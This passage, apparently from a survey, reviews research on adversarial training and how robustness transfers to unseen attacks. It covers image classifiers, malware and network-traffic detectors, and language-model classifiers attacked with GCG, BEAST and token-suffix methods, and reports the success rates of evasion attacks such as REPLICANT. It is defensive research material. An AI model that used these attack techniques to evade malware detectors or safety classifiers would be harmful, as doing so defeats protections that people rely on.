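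The smaller set worked better against transferred attacks. The strongest attack in the comparison, which used several surrogates at once, reduced the accuracy of an undefended WideResNet classifier from 93.9% to 10.2%. Accuracy under this attack was 82.7% with standard adversarial training and 87.1% with Yang and colleagues' method.

One result suggests that the model had learned something narrower than robustness. It correctly labelled 88.6% of images altered by the kind of attack used in training but only 83.8% of unaltered images, even though a harmful change should not make an image easier to classify. The model may have learned to recognise traces left by attacks on ordinary surrogates and to use them as clues to the correct label.

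Tests with query-based attacks support this reading. Square Attack, the random search described earlier, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 58.7% after 100 queries and 1.9% after 2,500, compared with 48.9% and 0.2% for the undefended classifier. On a second architecture, the defended model's accuracy was 4.2% after 2,500 queries. Transferred attacks also worked better when the attacker could train a surrogate on the same augmented dataset with the same loss function. Accuracy then fell to between 31% and 43%, depending on the architecture and the version of the defence. Yang and colleagues consider this an extreme case, close to white-box access.

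They recommend combining the method with a defence that distorts the classifier's output scores to misdirect an attacker's search. The combination kept 78.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries, but the score defence alone kept 71.8%, so most of the protection came from distorting the scores. An attack that reads only the label would not receive those scores.

### Distortions that training did not include

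The attacks described so far make small changes to individual pixels. In 2019, Kang and colleagues tested whether training against such changes helps with other distortions. They trained 48 models against eight types of attack on 100 ImageNet classes and evaluated them on ImageNet-UA, a benchmark with six attacks. These are small total pixel changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Each attack optimises its distortion against the model. For example, light snowfall with an optimised intensity and direction exposed weaknesses more effectively than heavy random snowfall.

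The benchmark compares a model *M* with models trained specifically against each attack *A*:

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy when the distortion has size ε<sub>k</sub>, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack. A score of 100 therefore means the model is as robust as one trained on the attack. Kang and colleagues used six sizes because testing only a single small one can hide a weakness.

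In the table, a per-pixel limit caps how much each value can change, measured in brightness levels, and a total limit caps the length of the whole change. The last column gives the average score across the six unseen attacks.

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Score against per-pixel changes | Average score against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel limit of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
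| Per-pixel limit of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel limit of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Total limit of 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Per-pixel limit of 16 and total limit of 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Some robustness carried over to unseen attacks, against which every trained model scored at least twice as high as the undefended one. But training against larger per-pixel changes eventually improved robustness only to per-pixel changes. Between limits of 4 and 16, the score against per-pixel changes rose from 72.1 to 89.1 while the average against unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5, so a developer who tested only the training attack would have seen steady improvement.

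Adding a second training attack doubled the computation and raised the best average by 0.2 points, leaving it far below the scores above 80 that came from training directly on an attack. Kang and colleagues also tried methods that generate no attacks and so need no attack queries. One of these, AugMix, blends randomly edited versions of each training image. It raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy, but this was still well below the best adversarial training.

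### How far robustness can extend

Dai and colleagues (2022) asked when training against attacks from a source space *S* makes a model robust to attacks from a target space *T*. They call an attacker foreseen if every alteration in *T* is also in *S*. In that case, the worst loss over *T* cannot exceed the worst loss over *S*.

For unforeseen attackers, who have every alteration in *S* and more, they bound the extra loss by measuring how much the alterations move the features that a model computes. If *h*(*x*) is the list of features for input *x*, the variation of *h* over the target space is

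$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

This is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an input, averaged over inputs. Suppose that the final classification step stretches distances by a factor of at most *a*, and that the loss changes by at most *b* for each unit of change in the output. Then

$$R^{T}_{\text{pop}}-R^{S}_{\text{pop}}\le a\,b\,V(h,T)$$

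The proof is that the worst alteration in *T* and the worst in *S* both belong to *T*, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition. With *a* = *b* = 1 and a variation of 0.3, the unforeseen attacker can raise the average loss by at most 0.3.

A developer who does not know *T* cannot measure *V*(*h*, *T*), so Dai and colleagues assume that small variation over the source implies small variation over the target. They prove this for a class of linear feature extractors and for attacks that limit the size of a change in standard ways. The assumption can fail completely if training uses only unaltered images, because the source variation is then zero for every model and contains no information about the target. They have not proved it for neural networks, but measurements on 315 saved versions of one network fitted the assumption for two common types of pixel change.

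The theory suggests adding a penalty during training to reduce the source variation. The next table compares robust accuracy with and without the penalty for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value. Each test in the last four columns also includes the training attack, so its accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy against the training attack alone.

| Training | No attack | Training attack | Changes of up to 12 levels | Warping | Recolouring | All tested attacks |
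|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| With penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |

Recolouring caused no measurable loss beyond the training attack, but warping fooled the ordinary model on nearly every image. An average over new attacks can therefore hide the difference between complete protection and almost none. The penalty helped most where the original training had failed, but it reduced ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points, and at least one attack still succeeded on 87% of images.

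In these experiments, the features were the classifier's raw output scores. A defender who receives those scores could in principle estimate the penalty with queries, but would have to search for both an attack on each image and two alterations of the image whose scores differ as much as possible. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that training with the penalty requires more computation even with gradients, and that their bound can be too loose to predict the loss from a new attack.

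### Adding new attacks as they appear

Later work suggests that training a model once is unlikely to protect it against every type of attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a broad benchmark in which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy against its worst attack. They propose that developers also plan how to recover from new attacks. In their view, a defence should offer some protection when a new type of attack appears, regain good accuracy soon afterwards, and keep its robustness to earlier attacks and its accuracy on ordinary images.

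Fine-tuning the deployed model on examples of the new attack weakens its robustness to earlier ones. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) proved that the difference in a model's robustness to two attacks is limited by how far each attack moves the model's raw output scores. They penalized this movement during both initial training and later updates. In experiments on three image datasets with more than 100 combinations of attacks, the penalty improved robust accuracy and added little training time.

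For a defender who pays for queries, updating a model spreads the cost of generating attacks over time. It also adds a recurring cost, because after each update the defender has to rerun the earlier attacks to check whether the model still resists them.

### Why robustness carries over to some unseen attacks

The poor results against fog and warping seem to conflict with those of Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), who ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers in *RobustBlack*, allowing changes of up to 4 brightness levels per value. LGV, one of the strongest attacks, generates adversarial images using a collection of models close to a single surrogate. It succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended classifier but on only 2.17% against a defence from 2020. That defence used ordinary adversarial training with white-box access and did not train on LGV attacks.

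Dai and colleagues' definitions explain most of the difference. LGV is an unseen attack from a foreseen attacker, because it is a new way to search for small pixel changes and the defended model had already been trained on such changes. Fog and warping produce images outside the pixel limit, so a low worst-case loss inside that limit gives no assurance about them.

Results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fit this explanation. AutoAttack, a standard test that combines three gradient attacks with Square Attack, succeeded on 43.8% of images. Square Attack alone succeeded on 16.1%, and LGV on 2.9%. The network still had many weaknesses within the pixel limit, and the black-box attacks found only some of them. Across the nine defended models in the study, models more robust to AutoAttack also tended to be more robust to black-box attacks, although the trend levelled off among the most robust.

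Robustness can fail to transfer even when the training and test attacks come from the same space. Yang and colleagues trained and tested their model within the same pixel limit, yet Square Attack defeated it on almost every image. The guarantee for foreseen attackers depends on the worst loss in the source space, which training on a fixed set of attacks from other models had not reduced. In the earlier breakdown of errors, this failure came from an imperfect search, whereas the failures against fog and warping came from new alterations. More queries per image can reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

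The success of the 2020 defence is therefore limited evidence that defenders with query-only access can succeed too. Its developers could use gradients throughout training to search for image changes that caused errors in the current model. A defender with only queries can expect similar protection only if the search comes reasonably close to finding the worst permitted change, which takes more queries as the model improves.

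The 2.17% figure also depends on the attacker's choice of surrogate. LGV used an undefended surrogate, which had weaknesses that the hardened target no longer shared. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained surrogates, the average success rate of their black-box attacks on hardened targets rose by 6.4 percentage points. The success rate of BASES, which adjusts a group of surrogates using query feedback, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against one of the most robust models. LGV was one of two attacks that did not improve consistently, perhaps because it removes some of the surrogate's robustness when preparing it. Against an undefended target, adversarially trained surrogates lowered the success rate by an average of 35 percentage points.

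A similar effect weakened one defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard for resistance to AutoAttack, but seven of the surrogate-based attacks succeeded more often against it than against models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates exploited its ordinary network.

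## Experiments on malware, network traffic and text classifiers

Any combination of pixel values is an image, so an attacker can change each pixel independently. But altered malware must still work, altered network traffic must follow network protocols, and an altered sentence must make sense to a reader. Many changes computed from a gradient violate these requirements, and attacks that meet them take longer to generate.

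### From features back to working objects

One common type of detector represents each Android app as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, each showing whether the app has a certain feature, such as a permission or a call to a system function. As McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *REPLICANT*, an attacker must add real code to change a 0 to a 1, and changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing code that the malware needs. The list also leaves out much of the program, so different programs can produce the same list.

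Features of network traffic depend on one another. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a detector that records the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. The total must equal the product of the other two, so an attack that changes only one of the three numbers produces values that real traffic could not have.

Because of obstacles like these, attacks on program files are almost always black-box, according to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025).

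### Cheap attacks in place of realistic ones

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether developers could avoid this work by training on attacks that are easier to generate but ignore some or all of the requirements. They compared these with realistic attacks on three tasks.

The text experiments used one attack that takes little compute, DeepWordBug, which changes characters in influential words. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

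The traffic task was to detect botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The less compute-intensive attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) on the list of features. The realistic attack, FENCE, also follows the gradient but adjusts related features together so that their values remain consistent.

For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits program files. The alternatives were PGD and MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that changes the features within a list of known constraints. Features that meet these constraints may not match any program that exists.

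| Task | Attack | Realistic | Average seconds per example | Time relative to the fastest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

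Generating 1,500 examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED, at 45.3 seconds each, and three seconds with PGD. The paper's other estimate for AIMED, one to two minutes per file, would imply 25 to 50 hours.

The next table shows robust accuracy against realistic attacks. The models in the last column were trained on attacks from FENCE for traffic, TextFooler for text and AIMED for malware. The low-compute attack is DeepWordBug for text and PGD for traffic and malware.

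| Dataset | Test attack | Original model | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic, Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic, Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
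| News topics | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on the easily generated attack gave the traffic detectors 100% robust accuracy against FENCE in the results table, though the paper's text gives slightly lower figures. It also reduced performance on ordinary data less than training on FENCE did. But only the Neris detector had no resistance to FENCE before this training. The Rbot detector was also poor at its basic task, ranking a random botnet example above a random ordinary one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both traffic attacks use gradients, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that a developer must find with queries.

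For text, training on DeepWordBug provided 36% to 56% of the improvement against PWWS that training on TextFooler did. Generating up to four times as many DeepWordBug examples did not close the gap. Although PWWS was not used in training, it is closely related to TextFooler, and it still fooled the film-review model in 72% of cases after realistic training.

The two faster attacks, PGD and MoEvA2, barely helped the malware detector. Training on PGD examples raised robust accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, and training on MoEvA2 examples lowered it by 0.5. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not noticeably change either result. MoEvA2 takes almost as long as AIMED, and all its examples met the known constraints, so a longer search and a partial list of constraints were not enough to make the detector more robust. The PGD result is harder to interpret because the detector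 was a random forest, which has no gradients. The researchers therefore crafted the PGD examples on a neural network, and some of them may never have fooled the forest.

The 95.24% for realistic training comes from a test against AIMED, the same attack used in training. This result shows that a developer can train a detector to resist AIMED, but not that the detector would resist an attack that edits files differently.

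### Direction, distance and spread

To explain why the three tasks gave such different results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move an input. They made the comparison in the detector's input features for traffic and malware, and in the model's last hidden layer for text.

They measured direction by taking the change that each attack makes to the same original input and calculating the cosine between the two changes.

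They measured distance with a ratio they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x_{\text{near}})}$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x̂* is the attacked version and *D* is the distance between two inputs. *x*<sub>near</sub> is the real example closest to *x* that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. For malware, this is the most similar harmless program that the detector classifies correctly. A ratio of 0.5 means that the attacked version is half as far from the original as that example is.

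| Dataset | Cosine between cheap and realistic attacks | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection from cheap training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Complete |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Complete |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Complete |
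| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

Both measures separate malware from the other tasks. AIMED moved files much further than PGD did, and in a different direction. But AIMED's average of 42.26 may come from a few extreme files, because its standard deviation is probably 629. The paper lists that value for MoEvA2, whose mean is only 0.02, and lists zero for AIMED, so the two values were probably swapped.

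Neither measure explains why training on easily generated attacks worked better for traffic than for text. The cosine is higher for tweets than for Neris. The two text attacks are also almost equally aggressive, whereas FENCE moved Neris examples four times as far as PGD did.

For text, the researchers point to spread, which they measured by adding up the distances from each attack's examples to their average position. For positive film reviews, this sum was 72% higher for TextFooler than for DeepWordBug, and in a plot, TextFooler's examples also covered more of the region between the two classes. But the sum also grows with the number of examples, so an attack that succeeds more often scores higher even if its examples are no more varied.

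For network traffic, PGD and FENCE both relied most on the number of bytes sent from port 443. A detector that learns not to rely on this number can resist both attacks. The malware attacks had less in common. MoEvA2 changed only features related to byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed many features that record which system functions a program imports.

These explanations fit the results, but the researchers developed them afterwards from only three tasks. To use the measures to predict whether training on easily generated examples would work, a developer would need some realistic attacks for comparison. Training a model on a small set of easily generated examples and testing it against those attacks would answer the question more directly. Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend such a trial, and argue that if a small number of these examples doesn't help, a larger number never will.

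### Later tests of cheap attacks

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained their antivirus model on gradient attacks and then tested it against an attacker that made only realistic changes. With up to 1,000 changes per report, the attack success rate was 73.8% against the original model and 72.2% after gradient training. Training on realistic changes reduced it to 0%.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) challenge the general conclusion. In their experiments on Android malware, realistic examples improved robustness only under some conditions, and generating more adversarial examples could be worthwhile. The outcome depended on the model type, the features and the proportion of adversarial examples in the training data. They suggest that a simple linear classifier can lose earlier corrections when it learns from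 new attacks, while a more flexible model can keep both the old corrections and the new ones. A result from one random forest may therefore not apply to other detectors.

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues found that training on an attack that takes little compute did help. They studied neural networks that read a program's bytes directly rather than extracted features. One of their training attacks changed the most influential bytes without regard to the file's structure, and such changes would normally break the program. Training on it still gave some robustness against all three realistic attacks tested. This may have worked better than changing the features of malware, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, because the low-compute attack and the realistic ones all change the bytes that the network reads.

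### Making realistic attacks affordable

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues generated realistic examples by editing sandbox reports directly, without running every altered program. This took 45 hours. Running each new variant in the sandbox for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years over a full course of adversarial training.

To keep the edits realistic, the researchers allowed additions anywhere in the report and replacements anywhere except in the list of system functions, but no removals. If an edit renamed a file, the new name had to appear wherever the old one had. They modified the sandbox software to show that such changes were possible and checked a few programs by hand.

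This method needs only the features that a malicious program would produce, so the defender doesn't have to build a working program, as an attacker would. However, the defender must know in advance how each permitted edit changes the features, and the training set cannot include edits that nobody has thought to list.

Lucas and colleagues kept editing real files and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes on 13 servers. Each adversarial example took 30 seconds to a few hours to generate, so an epoch of training would have taken months on a single process. Running the attacks in parallel cut this to one to ten days but did not reduce the computation for each attack. They also trained on weaker versions of the attacks, which took less computation. After training, developers have to generate more attacks to compare the detectors. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware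 Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed quicker tests that identify the most robust detector in a group using about 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

### Testing with a different attacker

Rullo (2026) points out in *Phantomware* that evaluations of adversarial training for malware detectors often use the same attacks to generate the training and test examples. This makes it hard to tell whether a detector has become generally more robust. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues partly addressed the problem by training a new attacker from scratch after hardening the model. The new attacker could find different sequences of edits, but it chose from the same set of edits.

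Lucas and colleagues tested adversarial training on malware detection with three ways of altering a file. It reduced the success rate of the attack used in training from 90% to 5%, from 26% to 6% and from 84% to 30%. It also reduced the success of other attacks by up to 65%. Training on random changes of the same types did not help, so it was essential to search for changes that fooled the detector. These searches used the detector's gradients, which a defender with query-only access would not have.

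McFadden and colleagues came closer to that position. They studied seven Android malware detectors and an attacker that inserts pieces of code from harmless apps. The researchers knew in advance which features each piece would change, so the attacker could search without building every app. They compared two ways of choosing the pieces:

- A greedy attack ranks the pieces by how much each contributes to a harmless verdict and adds the most effective ones.
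- A reinforcement-learning attacker, called REPLICANT, learns from experience which pieces to combine.

Each detector went through 15 rounds of attack and retraining. For REPLICANT, the researchers trained a new attacker in every round and added all the distinct successful attacks it produced while learning to the training data. The paper calls this setting white-box, but REPLICANT needs only the app's features and the detector's confidence scores, not gradients. It could query the detector without limit. The table shows the average attack success rate after the final round.

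| Attack used in training | Success of the greedy attack | Success of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Training on REPLICANT gave better protection against the greedy attack than training on the greedy attack itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, because the greedy attack reuses a small set of code pieces while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. REPLICANT also trained for longer in later rounds to keep producing successful attacks, so the extra searching may have contributed.

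Results differed widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. After greedy training, the greedy attack succeeded on only 7.8% of malware against a random forest, but REPLICANT succeeded on 77.4%. A developer who tested it only with the greedy attack would have thought this detector was robust. After training on REPLICANT, one neural network was still vulnerable to the greedy attack, which succeeded on 51.2% of malware, slightly more than after greedy training.

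A version of REPLICANT that uses only the target's labels could reduce the number of queries a defender needs to generate attacks. The researchers trained it on surrogate detectors, then allowed it up to 20 queries to the target per app. It evaded detection for 78.8% of malware, with an average of 7.4 queries. Reusing attacks that had already fooled the surrogate worked for only 43.3%. The adversarial-training experiments did not use this version, so they do not show how robust a detector would become if trained on attacks generated with so few queries.

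### When attackers gain new edits

REPLICANT and the greedy attack searched differently but could make the same edits. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors with half of the code pieces and gradually gave attackers the other half. REPLICANT's success rate against detectors trained on its own attacks rose from 8.7% with the original half to 91.3% with the full set. Against detectors trained on the greedy attack, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

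This matches Dai and colleagues' distinction between foreseen and unforeseen attackers. Varied training helped greatly against an attacker who searched the same edits in a new way, but gave little protection once the attacker had twice as many edits to choose from. Developers can therefore gain more from listing possible edits thoroughly than from searching a short list more deeply.

Other file-level attacks can also behave differently from those used to design a defence. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies detectors that adapt as malware changes. Adversarial training on the original data was essential against gradient attacks on the features. It added little protection against MalGuise, a black-box attack that edits program files, and severely reduced performance on ordinary files. The detector resisted MalGuise surprisingly well without a defence, which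 left less room for improvement.

### Combining several attacks

Training on several attacks can cover more kinds of edits. Lucas and colleagues trained one detector on three attacks and found that it was almost as robust against each as the best detector for that attack. This test did not include any other attacks.

Rullo used 11 attacks to prepare a detector for new versions of malware families with only five known examples each. Generating the attacks took about 655 minutes per family, without checking that the files still worked. One attack produced 56% of the adversarial examples, while each of the others failed on 44% to 99% of the files.

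The original detector recognised only one of ten test files from the Vflooder malware family. Fine-tuning on five examples from one attack raised this to all ten, but 49 examples from another raised it only to four. Combining 55 examples from three of the less useful attacks also gave four. Rullo concludes that the variety of examples matters more than their number, but this detailed comparison covers only two families, and the test files were naturally occurring variants, not adversarial examples.

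Rullo's own method, Phantomware, avoids generating attacks by shifting the detector's internal representation of harmless programs towards features typical of a malware family. The resulting training examples match no real file and take about six minutes per family to generate. Detectors trained this way recognised 96% of 1,961 adversarial files without having trained on any of them. All these files targeted the original detector, so an attacker who adapted to the new one might do better. The method also requires access to the detector's internal representation, so a defender who can only send queries cannot use it.

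### Maintaining robustness as software changes

Adversarial training affects how well a detector handles ordinary apps, and the effect changes over time. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Training on REPLICANT lowered the average score from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing, but over three years it raised the average from 26.7 to 29.5. Both three-year scores are low because malware and harmless apps had changed so much.

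Updating the detectors every month with 400 new apps raised the three-year F1 score to 47.9, but it also raised the success rate of a fixed REPLICANT attacker from 0.1% to 19.4% of malware. When the researchers also ran a new round of attacks for each update, the success rate was 0.6% and the F1 score was 49.0. An attacker that adapted to the updated detectors might succeed more often than this fixed one.

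## Language models tested on attacks absent from training

Some language models are classifiers, which read a text and choose a label for it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers against one attack, then tested them on attacks increasingly different from it.

### Training against one attack

The experiments used two families of open models, Pythia with up to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with up to 14 billion. The six classification tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and picking the more harmless of two chatbot replies. Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text.

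| Attack | Access needed | Tokens added | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | Labels | 10 | Up to 2,048 in training |
| BEAST | Scores | 25 | About 1,200 |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 10 | Up to 8,192 in training |

RandomToken tries random strings until one works. BEAST builds a string one token at a time, keeping the seven most damaging candidates at each step. GCG is the gradient attack used to train R2D2.

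Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. GCG succeeded on almost every film review against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training then proceeded in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts, using the current model as the target, and add the results to a pool.
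2. Assemble 1,000 texts, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. Once the pool holds more than 800, favour recent attacks and those that cause a high loss.
3. Train the model on these texts and save a copy for testing.

Howe and colleagues lengthened the GCG search from 8 steps to 64 during training, because attacks of fixed strength soon rarely succeeded. Each step tests 128 candidate strings, so generating 200 new attacks takes up to 1.6 million model runs.

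On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, after only 1,000 attacked texts. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness, so they suit a defender limited mainly by the number of attacks.

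### How far the protection extends

The tests cover several grades of unseen attack, from a longer run of the training attack to one that puts its text somewhere else.

| Training attack | Test attack | What was new | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | A stronger run | Good at every model size |
| GCG | BEAST | The search method and a longer string | Good at every model size |
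| RandomToken | GCG | A much stronger search | Limited, and weakest in large models |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | The position | Good in large models, partial in small ones |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | The position, by a large distance | None that was reliable |

The RandomToken result matters most to a defender with query-only access, because such a defender could have generated the training attacks. Training on them reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models benefited less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can improve just by learning to detect an unexpected string at the end of the input, while larger models need examples from a more sophisticated attack.

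This defender could use BEAST as a stronger source of training attacks, since it needs scores but no gradients. Howe and colleagues used BEAST only for testing, so their results do not show how well training on it would protect a model.

Moving the attack to the start of the text defeated models of every size. One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so a string at the start affects how they process everything after it, while a string at the end leaves the earlier processing unchanged. Left-to-right processing also prevented the attack from reusing earlier computation, so the test needed a lot of compute, and Howe and colleagues ran it with only one random seed.

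*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a similar limit for a spam detector retrained on two attacks and tested on seven others. On the five that make the same general kind of change as the training attacks, the detector came within 2.3 points of a fully adversarially trained version. The gap was 4.0 points for an attack that reorders text and 19.8 for one that substitutes look-alike characters. The paper calls this protection "class-bounded".

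### The balance between attack and defence

A defender can respond to stronger attacks by training for longer, and an attacker can respond by searching for longer. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation used for adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needs to succeed on 2% of texts. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means

$$A=k\,D^{\,b}$$

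Here *D* is the defender's computation, *A* is the computation the attacker needs for each text, *k* is a constant and *b* is the slope of the line. If the defender doubles *D*, the attacker needs 2<sup>*b*</sup> times as much computation to keep the same success rate.

The slope was below 1 for every model size studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubles its computation, the attacker needs 1.41 times as much as before to keep succeeding on 2% of texts. An attacker who also doubles its computation therefore succeeds on more than 2%. If the defender uses 100 times as much, the attacker needs 10 times as much.

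The slope describes only how quickly each side's computation must grow, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that attacking takes less computation in total. The defender trains the model once, and that training applies to every text and every attacker. *A* is the computation for attacking a single text, which an attacker must repeat for each new text.

Adversarial training can still be worthwhile for the defender. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% as much computation as a Pythia model's pretraining (its original training on general text) succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

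The balance also depends on model size. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so the attacker needs more computation for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if this trend continues. Part of the shift occurs because each query to a larger model takes more computation. Before adversarial training, attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more steps, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps. An attack that takes few queries might therefore remain practical even against a very large model.

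The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the test attack was absent from training. Extra training against the original GCG attack increased the compute an attacker needed by less when the attacker used BEAST, or a version of GCG that placed the attack string away from the end of the text. Most attackers will not use the attack the defender trained against, so the lines for GCG itself are probably too optimistic about the defence.

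Howe and colleagues suggest that perturbing a model's internal values, which takes less computation than GCG, might improve the slope. But if the method only reduced the defender's computation by a fixed factor, it would shift each line left without changing its slope. The computation the attacker needs would still grow more slowly than the defender's.

The experiments used adversarial training only on classifiers, the largest of which had about 12 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. The researchers also attacked Qwen2.5 models that write full answers and found that larger ones resisted better, but those models had only their developers' safety training. The plots therefore provide little evidence about the balance between attack and defense for a leading chatbot.

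### Models that score text

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied three kinds of language models that score texts. Retrievers find passages for a search, rerankers sort those passages, and reward models rate chatbot answers during training. Most of the attacks in the study succeed when an irrelevant passage or a worse answer gets the top score. An attack that inserts a sentence into a good text succeeds when the sentence raises the text's score.

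They compared attacks that edit the existing text with attacks that insert new text. Each editing attack could run for up to 512 steps and score up to 256 candidates per step, for a maximum of about 131,000 scores. The table shows the results for a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters, with the average number of steps in brackets. Each failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence | Inserted search query |
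|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| On simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| On embedding changes | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| On insertions | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% |
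| On all of these | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training the reranker on one kind of edit made other edits harder to find but did nothing against inserted sentences. Training on insertions almost eliminated the weakness to them but left the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits. The combined training protected against both edits and insertions, although it was less effective against gradient-guided swaps than training on those swaps alone.

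No model in the table was trained on swaps proposed by a language model. After combined training, an attack using these swaps still succeeded on 92.4% of attempts, almost as often as before, but took 116 steps on average instead of 88. At 256 candidates per step, that raises the average from about 22,000 scores to 30,000, an increase of about a third.

The difference between edits and insertions was less distinct for reward models. Training one on insertions alone increased the average number of steps for the unseen swap attack from 49 to 74, and combined training increased it to 83. In both cases the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time. Tamber and colleagues warn that shorter searches would have made all these models look more robust. For example, a test that stopped after 60 steps would have missed many successful attacks.

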